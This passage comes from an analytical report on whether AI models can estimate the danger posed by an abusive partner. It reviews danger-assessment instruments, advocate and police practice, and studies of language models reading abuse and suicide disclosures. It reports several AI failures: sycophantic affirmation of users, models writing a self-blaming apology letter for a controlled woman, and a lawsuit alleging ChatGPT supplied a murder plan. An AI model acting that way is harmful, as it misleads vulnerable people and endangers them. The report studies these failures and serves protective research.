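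These percentages come from women who had already sought help. If only 5% of the people who write to an assistant would suffer a severe assault over the same period, a high score with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise that probability to about 7%. Dropout also makes the follow-up rates less certain. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, 40% of participants in the Oklahoma study dropped out before their second interview, a similar share to RAVE's.

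The risk of severe assault is therefore a better reason for an assistant to estimate danger than the risk of a killing. But the assistant would have to say that it is predicting severe assault. If it used the 30% figure in a warning that her partner might kill her, she would overestimate her risk of death by a factor of more than 100.

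## Whether a language model can judge danger from what a person chooses to write

The accuracy figures for danger instruments are based on people's answers to a fixed list of questions. A language model making a silent estimate asks no questions, so it has only what the person happened to mention. The direct test would be to collect messages about abusive partners, have a model estimate the danger, and find out later what those partners did. None of the studies below did this, but they test parts of the task or similar tasks in other fields.

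### From a message to a danger level

A silent estimate involves four steps, even if the model runs them together:

1. Find statements that match known danger signs.
2. Decide whether each sign is present, absent or unmentioned.
3. Combine the answers.
4. Turn the result into a level, such as "high".

In the invented message about the jealous boyfriend, the choking and the gun are easy to find, but the jealousy is less clear. The Danger Assessment item is about violent and constant jealousy, and the woman says only that he gets jealous and went through her phone. A careful reader could mark jealousy and control as present or as uncertain.

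The signs she doesn't mention make a much bigger difference. These are her scores on the weighted Danger Assessment under different assumptions about what she left out:

| Assumption | Score | Level |
|---|---:|---|
| Only the choking and the gun count, and every other answer is no | 6 | Variable danger |
| Jealousy and control also count | 8 | Increased danger |
| He is also out of work and has threatened to kill her | 15 | Severe danger |
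| He has also threatened her with a weapon | 18 | Extreme danger |

Her message fits all four levels. The last row differs from the second by only three facts, which she could easily leave out when asking how to calm someone down.

A model could also fill the gaps with averages. In the homicide study, the comparison women averaged 3.2 yeses on the original 15 questions, about 0.3 of which came from the questions on choking and guns. If the woman in the example resembled them on the other 13 questions, she would have about 2.9 more yeses, for a total of about 4.9. If she resembled the murdered women on those questions, her total would be about 8.3. If the model counted every gap as a no, her total would be 2. The study's cutoffs are 4 and 8, so the first total falls between them, the second above both, and the third below both.

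The right average to use depends on how dangerous the boyfriend is, which is what the model has to estimate. Since killings are rare, 4.9 is a better guess than 8.3. But 4.9 is probably still too low, because women whose partners have choked them tend to have more of the other signs.

A good estimate would give more weight to an omission when the person would probably have mentioned the fact if it were true. A woman asking about her partner's jealousy would probably say so if he had pointed a gun at her last night, so not mentioning it is some evidence that he didn't. But she would have no reason to mention that he had lost his job, so leaving that out is very weak evidence that he still has it.

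A system that tracked the gaps in a woman's account would often have to ask her for more information or report that it couldn't grade her danger. A language model told to choose a level will choose one, and a rating of "medium" doesn't show whether the model counted the gaps as noes or guessed at them.

### Recognising abuse in a written account

Early tests of whether models can recognise abuse were encouraging. *Exploring the efficacy of ChatGPT in understanding and identifying intimate partner violence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, on 500 posts about partner violence and 80 about non-violent family tension. All the posts came from forums where people seek help with partner violence. The model identified the violence correctly in 91.2% of cases. However, a program that labelled every post as partner violence would have been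 right 86% of the time, and people who write to such forums often already suspect that they are being abused.

The Reddit posts that Prama and colleagues used are closer to the jealous-boyfriend message, because many of the writers hadn't recognised the abuse. The gender-swapped versions show how consistent the models were, not how accurate. When the writer was a man, changing his partner from a man to a woman halved the odds that GPT found partner violence (an odds ratio of 0.50). The ratios for Grok 3, Llama 4 and Gemini 3 were between 0.75 and 0.83.

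The models' answers about physical abuse varied less with gender. GPT found it in 3.8% of posts when a woman wrote about a man and 4.2% when a man wrote about a woman. The partner's gender made no statistically significant difference for any of the four models. All four found emotional abuse less often when a man's partner was a woman, with odds ratios from 0.62 to 0.84. This suggests that gender affects how models interpret behaviour more than whether they detect concrete events. But 4% is only about 20 posts, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on physical abuse. The published results may also contain an error, since all ten of Gemini's figures for couples of two women are identical to its figures for couples of two men.

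If the same pattern holds for danger signs, a model should be fairly consistent about whether someone mentioned a gun and less consistent about whether a partner is controlling. The Danger Assessment includes both kinds of question.

### Agreement with people's own ratings of past risk

Vowels and colleagues came closest to testing whether a language model can judge the level of danger in partner violence. In autumn 2024 they recruited 50 people online, 36 of them women, who had experienced partner violence in the past. The participants answered questions about the abuse and rated the highest risk they had faced as none, low, medium or high. The researchers turned each person's answers into a short case description in the present tense, with some help from GPT-4 on style. They then asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, to rate the risk.

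GPT-4 gave the same rating as the participant in 88% of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 86%. Both named partner violence as the main type of risk every time. GPT-4's reported kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.90. Ordinary kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so this is presumably a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The agreement is much better than a model could achieve by always answering "high".

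But the participants were rating the risk to their "emotional or physical well-being", which is much broader than the risk of death. Someone whose partner humiliated her for years without ever hitting her could reasonably answer "high". A model could match her rating and still be unable to estimate how likely her partner was to kill her.

The participants were also looking back on relationships they had survived, and the researchers excluded anyone currently at risk. Even women in mortal danger often misjudge their risk, so a model that agreed perfectly with people's own ratings would repeat their mistakes.

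The case descriptions were also much more detailed and better organized than most messages to a chatbot. One describes Louise, a 22-year-old whose partner isolates her, monitors her movements, takes her earnings, pressures her into sex, and pushes and spits at her. The violence has escalated, but she does not believe her life is in immediate danger. Even this description omits whether he has a gun and whether he has choked her or threatened to kill her. When 39 of the participants later read the descriptions of their own cases, they rated the accuracy 3.4 out of 5 on average, so the descriptions had lost some of what mattered to them.

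The same researchers tested their three-model chatbot on ten simulated cases of partner violence. Research assistants played the users and started with everyday complaints, so the risk usually emerged between the third and fifth exchanges. The chatbot asked 95% of the required questions. In one case, a user said they were too scared to do anything their partner might not like, and the chatbot skipped some of the questions to address the user's immediate safety. That is a sensible response to a frightened person, but it makes the assessment less complete.

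Vowels and colleagues scored whether the chatbot asked its questions and how well it handled the conversation, but not whether its conclusions about danger were correct. Their result is better evidence for open assessment than for a silent estimate, since it shows that a model can ask someone most of a list of questions about danger without the conversation breaking down.

### Comparisons with experts on suicide and psychosis

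In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) tested Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, on 100 transcripts of real conversations about suicide from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four clinical psychologists rated each transcript for 16 suicide risk factors, and the researchers used the combined ratings to sort the transcripts into four risk levels of 25 each. The model then rated the transcripts for the same 16 factors.

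With plain instructions, the model identified only 6% of the very-high-risk cases. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised this to 31%, with a specificity of 92%. The model did well at judging whether the person heard voices but poorly at judging social withdrawal, even though the psychologists agreed closely on it. In one case, the model's output included the patient's confirmation of a suicide plan, followed by the conclusion that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

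With plain instructions and its randomness turned off, the model also gave the same answers every time about who was at very high risk, but it missed almost all of the people who were. A developer who checked only whether an assistant gives the same message the same rating each time would not notice this kind of failure.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) had 11 open models score 678 partial transcripts of clinical interviews, and larger and newer models did better. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged 93% of the people who met the criteria for high risk, but also 42% of those who did not. In more than half of its worst errors, it treated an ordinary experience, such as mistrust after something bad had happened, as a symptom. Of its summaries that experts checked, 2.7% contained invented details that affected the score, usually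 that a symptom was distressing or disrupted the person's life. A similar error about a partner's threats could change the danger rating.

This was an easier task than reading a chat message. Trained interviewers had asked about each symptom in turn, and Zhu and colleagues regraded each participant using only the symptoms that the transcript covered. The regrading was a fair way to test how the models read an interview, but it removed the problem of missing information.

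One of these models missed people in danger, while the other raised too many alarms. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports both kinds of error even among commercial models, which mostly agreed with clinicians about very low and very high risk but judged intermediate risk poorly. In a study of veterans, however, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high.

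Even a model whose judgments matched the experts' might not predict who will die. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a UK inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

### Danger signs scattered through a conversation

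Peart and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of 2026 models that includes domestic abuse. They wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks like replying to a friend, cooking pasta and working out a budget. They added five worrying remarks, either all in the last message or spread through the conversation one at a time. In the most serious abuse version, the user has stopped seeing friends, doubts her own judgement, is scared of setting her boyfriend off, needs his approval to spend money, and says he goes through her phone when he's in a mood.

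There were nine scenarios, three each on abuse, depression and psychosis. Mental health support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond to each, from gently suggesting support to putting safety before the task. These are the shares of final replies that met their standard across all nine:

| Model | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
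| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Within the abuse scenarios alone, the last four models also responded significantly more weakly to scattered remarks. The support workers' expectations hardly changed. One worker expected a weaker response to scattered remarks in one scenario, about depression.

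An Anthropic model scored the replies, which could have favoured the two Claude models, but its scores agreed closely with those of a researcher who checked 80 of the replies. A bigger limitation is that the scoring covered only the reply to the 21st message, so an assistant that had raised the abuse earlier and then returned to the task got no credit. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and used no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), so the same models might do better in a finished product.

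It is unclear from the replies whether a model failed to connect the remarks or connected them but addressed only the task. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' rules may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic asks Claude to offer information that users would want but haven't requested, while OpenAI puts more weight on what the user asked for. If a model recognised the danger but helped plan a weekend away without mentioning it, its silent estimate did not help the user.

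None of the abuse remarks mentions choking, a weapon or a threat to kill, so the test measures how models respond to coercive control. A model that passed it might still be poor at judging whether a partner will kill. The test also includes no harmless remarks that sound worrying, so the results don't show how often the better models would raise false alarms.

Real disclosures may be spread over months. Someone might mention the choking in August, the gun in October and the moving date in December, each in a separate chat. An assistant with no memory of earlier chats would have only one of these facts at a time. One with a memory would have to work out which facts were still true and whether they all concerned the same partner. Professionals also have trouble combining information over time. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of reviews of domestic killings, in six of which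 practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

### Excuses, self-blame and the language of the message

People often describe abuse in a way that excuses it. When the woman with the jealous boyfriend mentions that he choked her, she is explaining why things are not that bad. A model has to use the fact that he choked her while doubting the conclusion she draws from it.

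Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, ran a similar test in June 2026. In their scripted message, a woman says she refused to let her boyfriend see her location. She now thinks she was wrong and wants help writing a letter that apologises, accepts all the blame and promises to do what he says. They sent versions of this message to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

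GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five models declined outright in 70% of cases in English, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese. When the woman gave only affection as his motive, these five described the tracking as control in 60% of Chinese replies and 64% of English ones. The lower refusal rate in Chinese was therefore not mainly a failure to recognise control, since the models often identified it and still wrote the letter.

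In some languages, the man's excuse strongly affected how often the models called his behaviour controlling. In Hindi, the five models did so in 83% of replies when the woman said he only wanted to look after her, but in 40% when she said an ex had hurt him and cheated on him. In English, the range was 54% to 64%, with no reliable difference between excuses. The tracking and his demands were the same in every version, so a danger estimate based on these models' reading of his behaviour could change with his excuse and the language she wrote in.

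GPT-5.5 did very well on the letter test but very badly on the scattered remarks. The message in the letter test was about the boyfriend's control, whereas it came up only in passing in the other conversation, among questions about food and rent. The result on scattered remarks is more relevant here because people who mention danger only in passing are the main reason for wanting a silent estimate.

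Models also tend to take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Peart and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 widely used models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, when giving relationship advice, accepted the user's premises more in their second reply than in their first. That comparison covers only two replies, and the automated scoring of premises often disagreed with human scorers.

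A model that takes the user's side could underestimate the danger when a frightened woman says she is overreacting, or overestimate it when an angry person exaggerates an ordinary argument. The partner isn't there to give another version, but that is also true when an advocate talks to the woman alone.

### When the writer isn't the person in danger

Friends and relatives ask for advice too. A man who writes about his sister's boyfriend may have seen her bruises and know that the boyfriend has a gun, but not know whether he has choked her. Friends and relatives in the US homicide study often couldn't answer that question either, so the brother may not be able to answer it even if the model asks him directly.

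The tests on real text mostly avoid this problem. Thomas and colleagues excluded people who contacted the crisis service about someone else. Prama and colleagues kept only posts about two people with a clear victim and perpetrator.

An abuser may also claim to be the victim. Abusers commonly deny or minimise their violence and blame their partner for it, as Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) explain in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*. A man might truthfully write that his wife hit him, threatened to kill herself and is about to leave with the children, but leave out that he has been beating her for years.

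Asking him the danger questions openly wouldn't solve this, because he could lie. If the AI gave everyone the same response, it would at least not explicitly judge his wife to be dangerous, although he would still get the safety information.

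## How advocates use danger assessments alongside the victim's own judgement

A full Danger Assessment takes about an hour, and an advocate can ask the victim about anything she has left out, whereas a language model reading her message has to guess.

### A Danger Assessment session

ACWS's *Danger Assessment User Guide* (2019) describes how women's shelters in Alberta, Canada, carry out the assessment. ACWS is the province's shelter network and has worked with Campbell since 2002. Staff at emergency shelters aim to do the assessment within 48 hours of a woman's arrival, since she may leave within days. They avoid doing it straight after an assault or while she is very distressed. They find a quiet room and make sure someone is looking after her children.

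The worker first explains what the assessment is for, that it may bring back painful memories, who will see the answers, and when the shelter would have to pass information to the authorities. The woman can refuse or stop at any point, and the shelter will help her just the same.

Advocates begin with a calendar of the past year. The woman marks birthdays, holidays, paydays and other dates that help her remember, then adds the violent incidents, starting with the most recent month. She rates how severe each one was, and letters mark choking and emotional, financial, sexual or spiritual abuse. The advocate avoids leading questions. For example, the advocate might ask what else was happening in the house at the time, but not whether the woman's partner often attacks her when relatives visit.

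Seeing the dates of abuse together on a calendar can change a woman's answers. Alliance for HOPE International, a US organisation that advises centres where several agencies help abused people, cites Campbell's original work on the questionnaire. Of the women who first said the violence had not increased, 38% said that it had after filling in the calendar. An assistant that relied on their first answers would have missed the escalation.

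The worker then reads out 20 yes-or-no questions and explains what counts. A gun counts if the man owns it, wherever he keeps it, but not if he only has access to someone else's. A baseball bat counts as a lethal weapon, but a shoe doesn't. A blank scores the same as a no, so the worker makes sure the woman answers every question.

In 2019 the question on choking gained a second part, which adds two points if it has happened more than once or made the woman dizzy or pass out. The woman with the jealous boyfriend wrote that he hadn't choked her "since the summer", which leaves unclear whether those points apply. Her score is 6, in the lowest danger level, but the extra points would raise it to 8 and move her up a level. An advocate could find out with one question. Moving out would add four points under the Alberta scoring, one fewer than in Carepatron's template.

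Next, the worker and the woman discuss the score. The worker explains the danger level and what it means for the woman's safety, and makes clear that every level is serious and that hers could change quickly. The worker also checks how the woman is coping by watching her and asking her to rate her distress from 0 to 100. If the rating is 50 or more, they stop and the worker helps her calm down.

The advocate and the woman use her answers to the danger assessment to write a safety plan. They do this in conversation because a checklist can miss what is unusual about her situation. If the calendar of past abuse shows that her partner is violent on paydays, the plan can cover paydays. They discuss whether he can read her email or track her phone, and whom the children could call. If she intends to leave, the advocate advises her not to tell him. The plan also has to work if she stays, since many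 women don't want to leave.

### Training and the limits on what a score is for

Messing, a social work researcher who has developed versions of the Danger Assessment with Campbell, explains that practitioners can become certified to use it through live or online training. STRIVE's *Danger Assessment Training* advertised a one-day course with Campbell in March 2026, with a separate certification test for $25. The scoring instructions for one version, the *Danger Assessment for Immigrant Women (DA-I)* (2013), restrict its use to certified people. Adding up the points is easy, so the training is presumably more useful for learning to ask the questions and explain the result.

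Campbell and colleagues describe the questionnaire as a guide rather than a precise actuarial tool, and urge caution in using its scores for decisions about bail and sentencing. ACWS adds that shelters should not use a low score to limit the service a woman gets.

*Risk Assessment in Context* (Weisberg, 2016) introduces a special issue of *Domestic Violence Report* on risk assessment tools. In one of the issue's articles, Messing and Campbell advise practitioners to treat a risk tool as the best evidence of future danger, but to consider it together with their own expertise and the survivor's right to decide. Liberty Aldrich, a lawyer at the Center for Court Innovation, writes that risk tools are not evidence, and that judges should not use them to decide guilt or to grant or refuse a protective order. She also wants advocates involved, so that the tools make survivors safer instead of helping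 busy courts triage cases.

Alliance for HOPE International recommends using the Danger Assessment only with the survivor's knowledge and consent. It also prefers that the person asking the questions have a legal right to keep the answers confidential, as advocates do in some US states, because a court could otherwise force them to disclose what she said. An assistant that silently scored a woman's messages on these questions would go against the first recommendation. If it then mentioned shelters only to high scorers, it would also go against ACWS's rule about low scores.

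### The Lethality Assessment Program

Police can't spend an hour on a calendar during an emergency call. The Maryland Network Against Domestic Violence designed the Lethality Assessment Program (LAP) to put women in touch with an advocate while officers are still at the scene. Messing, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study*, describe the steps:

1. The officer asks the 11 questions of the Lethality Screen where the suspect cannot see or hear.
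2. The officer classes the woman as high risk if her answers meet the criteria, or if the officer believes she is in grave danger anyway.
3. The officer tells a high-risk woman that she is at high risk of homicide, and asks whether she will talk to an advocate by phone.
4. If she agrees, the officer calls the hotline and hands her the phone. The advocate keeps it brief, helps her plan for the next few hours or days, and encourages her to come in for more help.
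5. If she declines, the officer calls the hotline anyway for safety advice to pass on, and may ask her again during the call.

Women classed as high risk get an immediate call. Other women still hear that partner violence can be dangerous, learn about the risk factors for homicide and get a referral to local services. Officers in Oklahoma classed 563 women as high risk, 538 because of their answers and 25 because of the officer's own concern.

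Many women decline the call to an advocate. In Maryland in 2012, officers screened 12,108 people and classed 6,224 as high risk. Of the high-risk group, 3,277 talked to an advocate and 925 (about 15%) later used the service's counselling, legal help or shelter. These counts don't show how many would have found help without the program.

Messing and colleagues tried to answer that in the Oklahoma study by comparing women who had police contact before seven local forces adopted the program with women who had it afterwards. All were at high risk according to the screen or the officer. The earlier group received the usual police response, including a card with information about partner violence and a hotline number. In the later group, 61.6% of high-risk women talked to an advocate at the scene, and the main analysis excludes the others in that group.

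CrimeSolutions compares 202 women who had talked to an advocate with 212 who had received the usual response, after about seven months. In the first group, 31.2% sought domestic violence services, compared with 20.4% in the second, and 40.8% applied for a protection order, compared with 32.3%. The first group's violence scores were also lower, by an average of 14.71 points on a 168-point scale. The National Institute of Justice's *How Effective Are Lethality Assessment Programs for Addressing Intimate Partner Violence?* (2018) adds that women in this group were more likely to remove or hide their partner's weapons. Its summary of the effect on violence is confusing, since it reports no significant effect on frequency and then a significant reduction in severity and frequency. Messing and colleagues report significantly less physical violence.

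The researchers did not assign the women to these groups at random, so the advocate's call may not explain all of the difference. Services or police practice in Oklahoma could have changed between the two periods. The women who talked had also chosen to, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Lethality Assessment Program (Oklahoma)* notes that such women may already have been less likely to suffer further violence. The direction of this bias is hard to guess, because women were more likely to talk after a more severe attack, which suggests that they were in more danger, but less likely to talk if they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which might have made it harder for them to seek help later. The researchers adjusted for several differences, including earlier severe violence, but could not adjust for anything they had not measured.

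Even if the program works, the danger score may not be the reason. The women who did better had both heard a warning and talked to an advocate, and the study can't separate the two effects. The screen classed 79% of the earlier group as high risk, so it did little to narrow down who would get a call. Advocates probably provided most of the help, although a police officer's warning may have persuaded some women to talk to them.

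Oklahoma law now requires officers to complete the screen on qualifying calls. Training takes one to two hours, according to the Oklahoma Office of the Attorney General's *Lethality Assessment Protocol (LAP)*. The office is introducing a database that sends the answers straight to a local service, which can connect the victim with an advocate. This could help a victim who felt unable to talk with police in her home. But unless the officer asks her first, she loses some control over who knows about the abuse.

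Some people object to these mandates. Johnson's *Balancing Liberty, Dignity, and Safety*, which examines their consequences for abused women, observes that the required screening focuses only on the risk of homicide. A woman may care more about keeping her children or paying the rent, and a professional who has to produce a homicide score might not address either.

### Whether women already know their danger

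An assistant that simply asks women how much danger they are in relies on them knowing. The most often cited evidence that they may not know comes from the US homicide study. According to the friends and relatives the researchers interviewed, 49% of the murdered women had not thought the man would kill them. Campbell and colleagues conclude that women need a tool like the Danger Assessment to be fully aware of their risk.

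But the 49% doesn't show that these women misjudged the odds, because even a woman with a high score in the worked example above had only about a 1 in 446 chance of being killed within a year. Nearly every abused woman can reasonably predict that her partner won't kill her, although some who predict this will be wrong.

Comparing the murdered women with the other abused women is more informative. According to the same friends and relatives, about 49% of the murdered women believed that the man was capable of killing them, compared with 25% of the comparison women. This belief is therefore a warning sign, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. It would raise a woman's estimated risk in the example from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If she doesn't believe he could kill her, the estimate falls only to about 1 in 2,900, so not believing it is weak evidence that she is safe.

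Women have more evidence when they predict another assault, since many have seen what usually happens before one. ACWS cites three earlier studies to support the view that such predictions can be accurate. RAVE, the follow-up study in New York and Los Angeles, compared them with four instruments. Roehl and colleagues asked each woman to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the man was to seriously hurt her in the next year. These ratings predicted severe assault with an AUC of 0.61. That was lower than the Danger Assessment's 0.67 but slightly higher than the AUCs of the other three instruments, which were all much longer than this single question.

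Women's own ratings lost their advantage over those three instruments when the researchers allowed for protective action such as going to a shelter. The AUC for the women's ratings rose only to 0.62, about the same as two of the instruments and below DV-MOSAIC's 0.65. Roehl and colleagues suggest that women may already have taken their plans into account. A woman who knows she is about to go into hiding, or that her partner is in jail, can reasonably give a lower rating.

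The same study shows how much reassurance a low answer offers:

| Group in RAVE | Share severely assaulted during the follow-up |
|---|---:|
| Rated her own risk low (1–4) | 13% |
| Rated it moderate (5) | 21% |
| Rated it high (6–10) | 25% |
| Scored in the two lower Danger Assessment levels | 11% |
| Scored in the two upper levels | 30% |

A woman's low rating of her own risk was nearly as good a sign of safety as a score in the lower half of the Danger Assessment, but neither was very reliable. Of the 138 women who suffered a severe assault, 45 had rated their risk as low. Roehl and colleagues concluded that women predict their own risk fairly well, but not well enough to rely on their predictions alone.

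### When the score and the woman disagree

ACWS tells shelter workers what to do when a danger assessment score conflicts with the woman's judgement or their own. If a woman scores low but is afraid, they should take her fear into account in the safety plan. If she scores high but insists that her partner would never kill her, they should discuss the difference with her. If the score is low but the worker senses danger, the worker should follow her own judgement.

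That last instruction makes sense as a safeguard, because a worker's concern can increase the attention a woman gets and a low score can't reduce it. LAP officers can also class a woman as high risk when the screen does not. The instruction does seem at odds with another of ACWS's claims, that the Danger Assessment predicts killings better than experts do. RAVE can't show whether that claim is right, because it didn't test experienced practitioners.

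Acting on a warning from either the Danger Assessment or the victim herself flags many women who will not be severely assaulted. In RAVE, the two upper levels of the Danger Assessment included 79% of the women who later suffered a severe assault, and a self-rating of 5 or more included about 67%. If the two measures' errors were unrelated, acting on either warning would identify about 93% of these women, but also about 75% of those who were not severely assaulted. The errors probably overlap, so both figures would be lower in practice. An advocate can accept so many false alarms because a warning leads to more careful planning with someone who has already asked for help.

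Advocates have other reasons not to treat a low score as proof of safety. ACWS warns that partners will kill some women who score in the lowest level, which it calls "variable risk" because the danger can change. In longer-stay shelters, staff repeat the assessment after six months, or sooner if something important in the woman's life changes. Idaho State Police's *Scoring the Danger Assessment Tool* advises users to be careful even at scores of 0 to 7, because danger may increase very quickly. It also advises them to trust their gut feeling whatever the score.

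ACWS also wants staff to offer the assessment to women who say they aren't afraid, and says expert judgement should not determine which women to screen. An assistant that offered the questions to everyone who discloses abuse would follow this practice more closely than one that waited for a warning sign.

### Apps in which women answer the questions themselves

The closest thing to an assistant using the Danger Assessment is myPlan, an app that helps women make decisions about their safety. Wood and colleagues drew their Kenyan data from a randomised trial of the app in three informal settlements in Nairobi. The women, aged 18 to 35, had recently experienced violence from a partner or been afraid of him. Half were assigned to the app and half to a standard list of legal, health, safety, counselling and financial services.

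The app first describes a healthy relationship, then asks about the woman's own relationship and shows her some warning signs. It presents the danger questions and her result only after that. She then compares her priorities in pairs, and the app uses her answers to build a safety plan. A shelter session follows a similar order, but the app leaves out the calendar.

In the pilot, the app first warned women of "imminent risk". The researchers had to change this to "increased risk" because the vast majority of women in the study were in the highest danger level. An assistant's developer could easily make the same mistake by borrowing wording from a country where high scores are less common.

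Because the trial compares the whole app with a list of services, it can't show what the danger score contributes. If app users ended up safer, the reason might be the plan, the weighing of priorities or the warning signs. Wood and colleagues' article reports how well the questions predicted violence, not whether the app reduced it. It does show that women will answer these questions on a screen, and 157 of the 177 women who had the app took part again three months later. But they used the app on a tablet in a private office with a research assistant there to help, and someone typing at home with her partner in the next room has neither.

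### What an assistant could do and what needs a person

An assistant could handle much of the interview. It could explain the purpose, ask for consent, take the victim through the calendar and questions, clarify what counts as a weapon, and add up the points correctly. It could ask how likely she thinks her partner is to hurt or kill her, and discuss any conflict between her answer and the score. It could do this in many languages and at three in the morning, when shelter staff may have no time for an hour-long conversation.

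A calendar filled in with an assistant would be harder to protect than one a shelter keeps in its own files, out of the partner's reach. The chat log might also lack the legal protection that some advocates can offer. An assistant could shorten the calendar or advise the woman on deleting the conversation, but a partner who often checks her phone may notice that something is missing.

An assistant can only partly judge a victim's distress through text. It can ask her to rate her distress from 0 to 100, but it can't see her go blank or start to shake, and it may not be able to tell whether she has stopped replying because she is upset or because her partner has come home. If he has choked her recently, the assistant can tell her to get medical care, but only a clinician can examine her. ACWS warns that a victim can die up to five days after being choked.

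Other parts of the work need someone who can act outside the conversation. LAP officers can drive a woman to a shelter, and advocates can bring in other agencies and check on her weeks later. An assistant run by a hotline might be able to transfer her to a live advocate, which would be close to what the officer does by handing her the phone. A general-purpose assistant will more often give her some information and a number to call, much like the card Oklahoma police handed out before the program began.

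## What missed danger and false alarms cost

If an assistant gives everyone who discloses abuse the same number to call, a wrong guess about how dangerous the partner is can't make its reply worse. Once the guess shapes the reply, how much a mistake matters depends on what the assistant does with the guess.

### When the assistant misses the danger

For the woman with the jealous boyfriend, a miss would probably look like sensible relationship advice. The assistant might suggest that she pick a calm moment to talk about trust, and tell him about the move before the 14th so that he doesn't feel deceived. That would be fine with most jealous boyfriends, but this man has choked her and cleans his gun when he's in a mood, so it could set off an attack. Campbell warns women against that conversation. The reply might also leave out the choking, which would seem to confirm her view that "it's not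 like that". If it doesn't mention an advocate, she may not learn that she could talk to one.

Several current models made this kind of mistake in the letter test and the test with scattered remarks. Safety Net, the technology project of the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), warns survivors that comfort from an AI tool can sound human and still be misleading. Nobody seems to have counted how often women are harmed after such replies.

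For human professionals, the evidence is mostly case histories. Roehl and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who assessed a man for suicide risk in an emergency department. The psychiatrist did not consider the man's violence towards his wife, their recent separation, his destruction of her property or his access to guns, and let him go. Within hours, the man killed his wife and himself.

Recognising the danger doesn't always protect the victim. Galina Komar told a judge that her ex-boyfriend would kill her, but the judge released him, and he shot her at the car lot where she worked. A district attorney's project for high-risk victims had given her a phone connected to the police. She didn't have it with her that day, but the police probably couldn't have reached her in time even if she had. In another case, a police programme offered a woman counselling and safety planning because of her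 repeated emergency calls. She declined, and her husband later shot her.

### When the alarm is false

In the example of 100,000 abused women, about 12,900 score 7 or more on the Danger Assessment and survive the year. A warning about homicide is a false alarm for all of them, but many will suffer a severe assault, so the warning may still help them.

A false alarm can also do harm, since some women will be badly frightened for no reason. Roehl and colleagues worry that an overzealous response puts women off seeking help again, though they give no figures for how often this happens. Someone who asked about jealousy and got a long warning about murder may close the chat before she sees the advocate's number.

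An alarm that pushes a woman to leave could be much worse. In the US homicide study, women who had left a highly controlling man had higher odds of being killed. That doesn't prove that leaving caused the killings, since women may leave because the danger is already growing. Roehl and colleagues noted in 2005 that research on the danger of separation hadn't compared abused women who leave with those who stay. Still, an assistant that persuades a woman to leave immediately, without a plan, may move her into the most dangerous weeks of the relationship.

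False alarms can hurt the partner too. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then gave her a personalised plan for murdering him. These are allegations, and the case is extreme, but they illustrate how an assistant could lead someone to see danger that isn't there, as well as to overlook real danger.

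### When an estimate should change the reply

A simple rule from decision theory connects the size of these harms to the estimate. Let *p* be the chance that the partner will kill the woman if the assistant does nothing special. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

The assistant should therefore act when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

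*Developing a Practical Forecasting Screener for Domestic Violence Incidents* (Berk, Sorenson and He, 2004) gives an example from Los Angeles County, where 21% of the households that sheriff's deputies visited had another call within three months. If missing a repeat call is ten times as bad as a false alarm, someone with no other information should predict another call for every household, because 10 × 0.21 is greater than 1 × 0.79. If the two errors are equally bad, they should predict no calls, because 0.21 is less than 0.79.

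Among the 100,000 women, with a cutoff of 7, the odds of being killed are about 1 to 445 for high scorers and about 1 to 4,150 for low scorers. The score therefore changes the decision only if a missed killing counts between about 445 and 4,150 times as much as a false alarm. At 1,000 times, for example, the assistant should act for the high scorers only. At 200 times, it should act for nobody, because even the high scorers' odds are too low. At 10,000 times, it should act for everybody.

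The range depends on the cutoff and the outcome:

| Outcome and high-risk group | Act for nobody if a miss counts less than | Act for everybody if a miss counts more than |
|---|---:|---:|
| Killing, score of 4 or more | 940 false alarms | 7,320 false alarms |
| Killing, score of 7 or more | 445 | 4,150 |
| Killing, score of 9 or more | 316 | 3,110 |
| Severe assault in RAVE, two upper danger levels | 2.4 | 8.2 |

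A lower base rate moves the whole range up. At the rate of killings in England and Wales, a score of 7 would matter only if a miss counted between about 8,200 and 77,000 times as much as a false alarm. The range is also wider for a test that separates the groups better, and the killing rows are wider than the RAVE row partly because the comparison women in the homicide study were easier to tell apart from the homicide cases.

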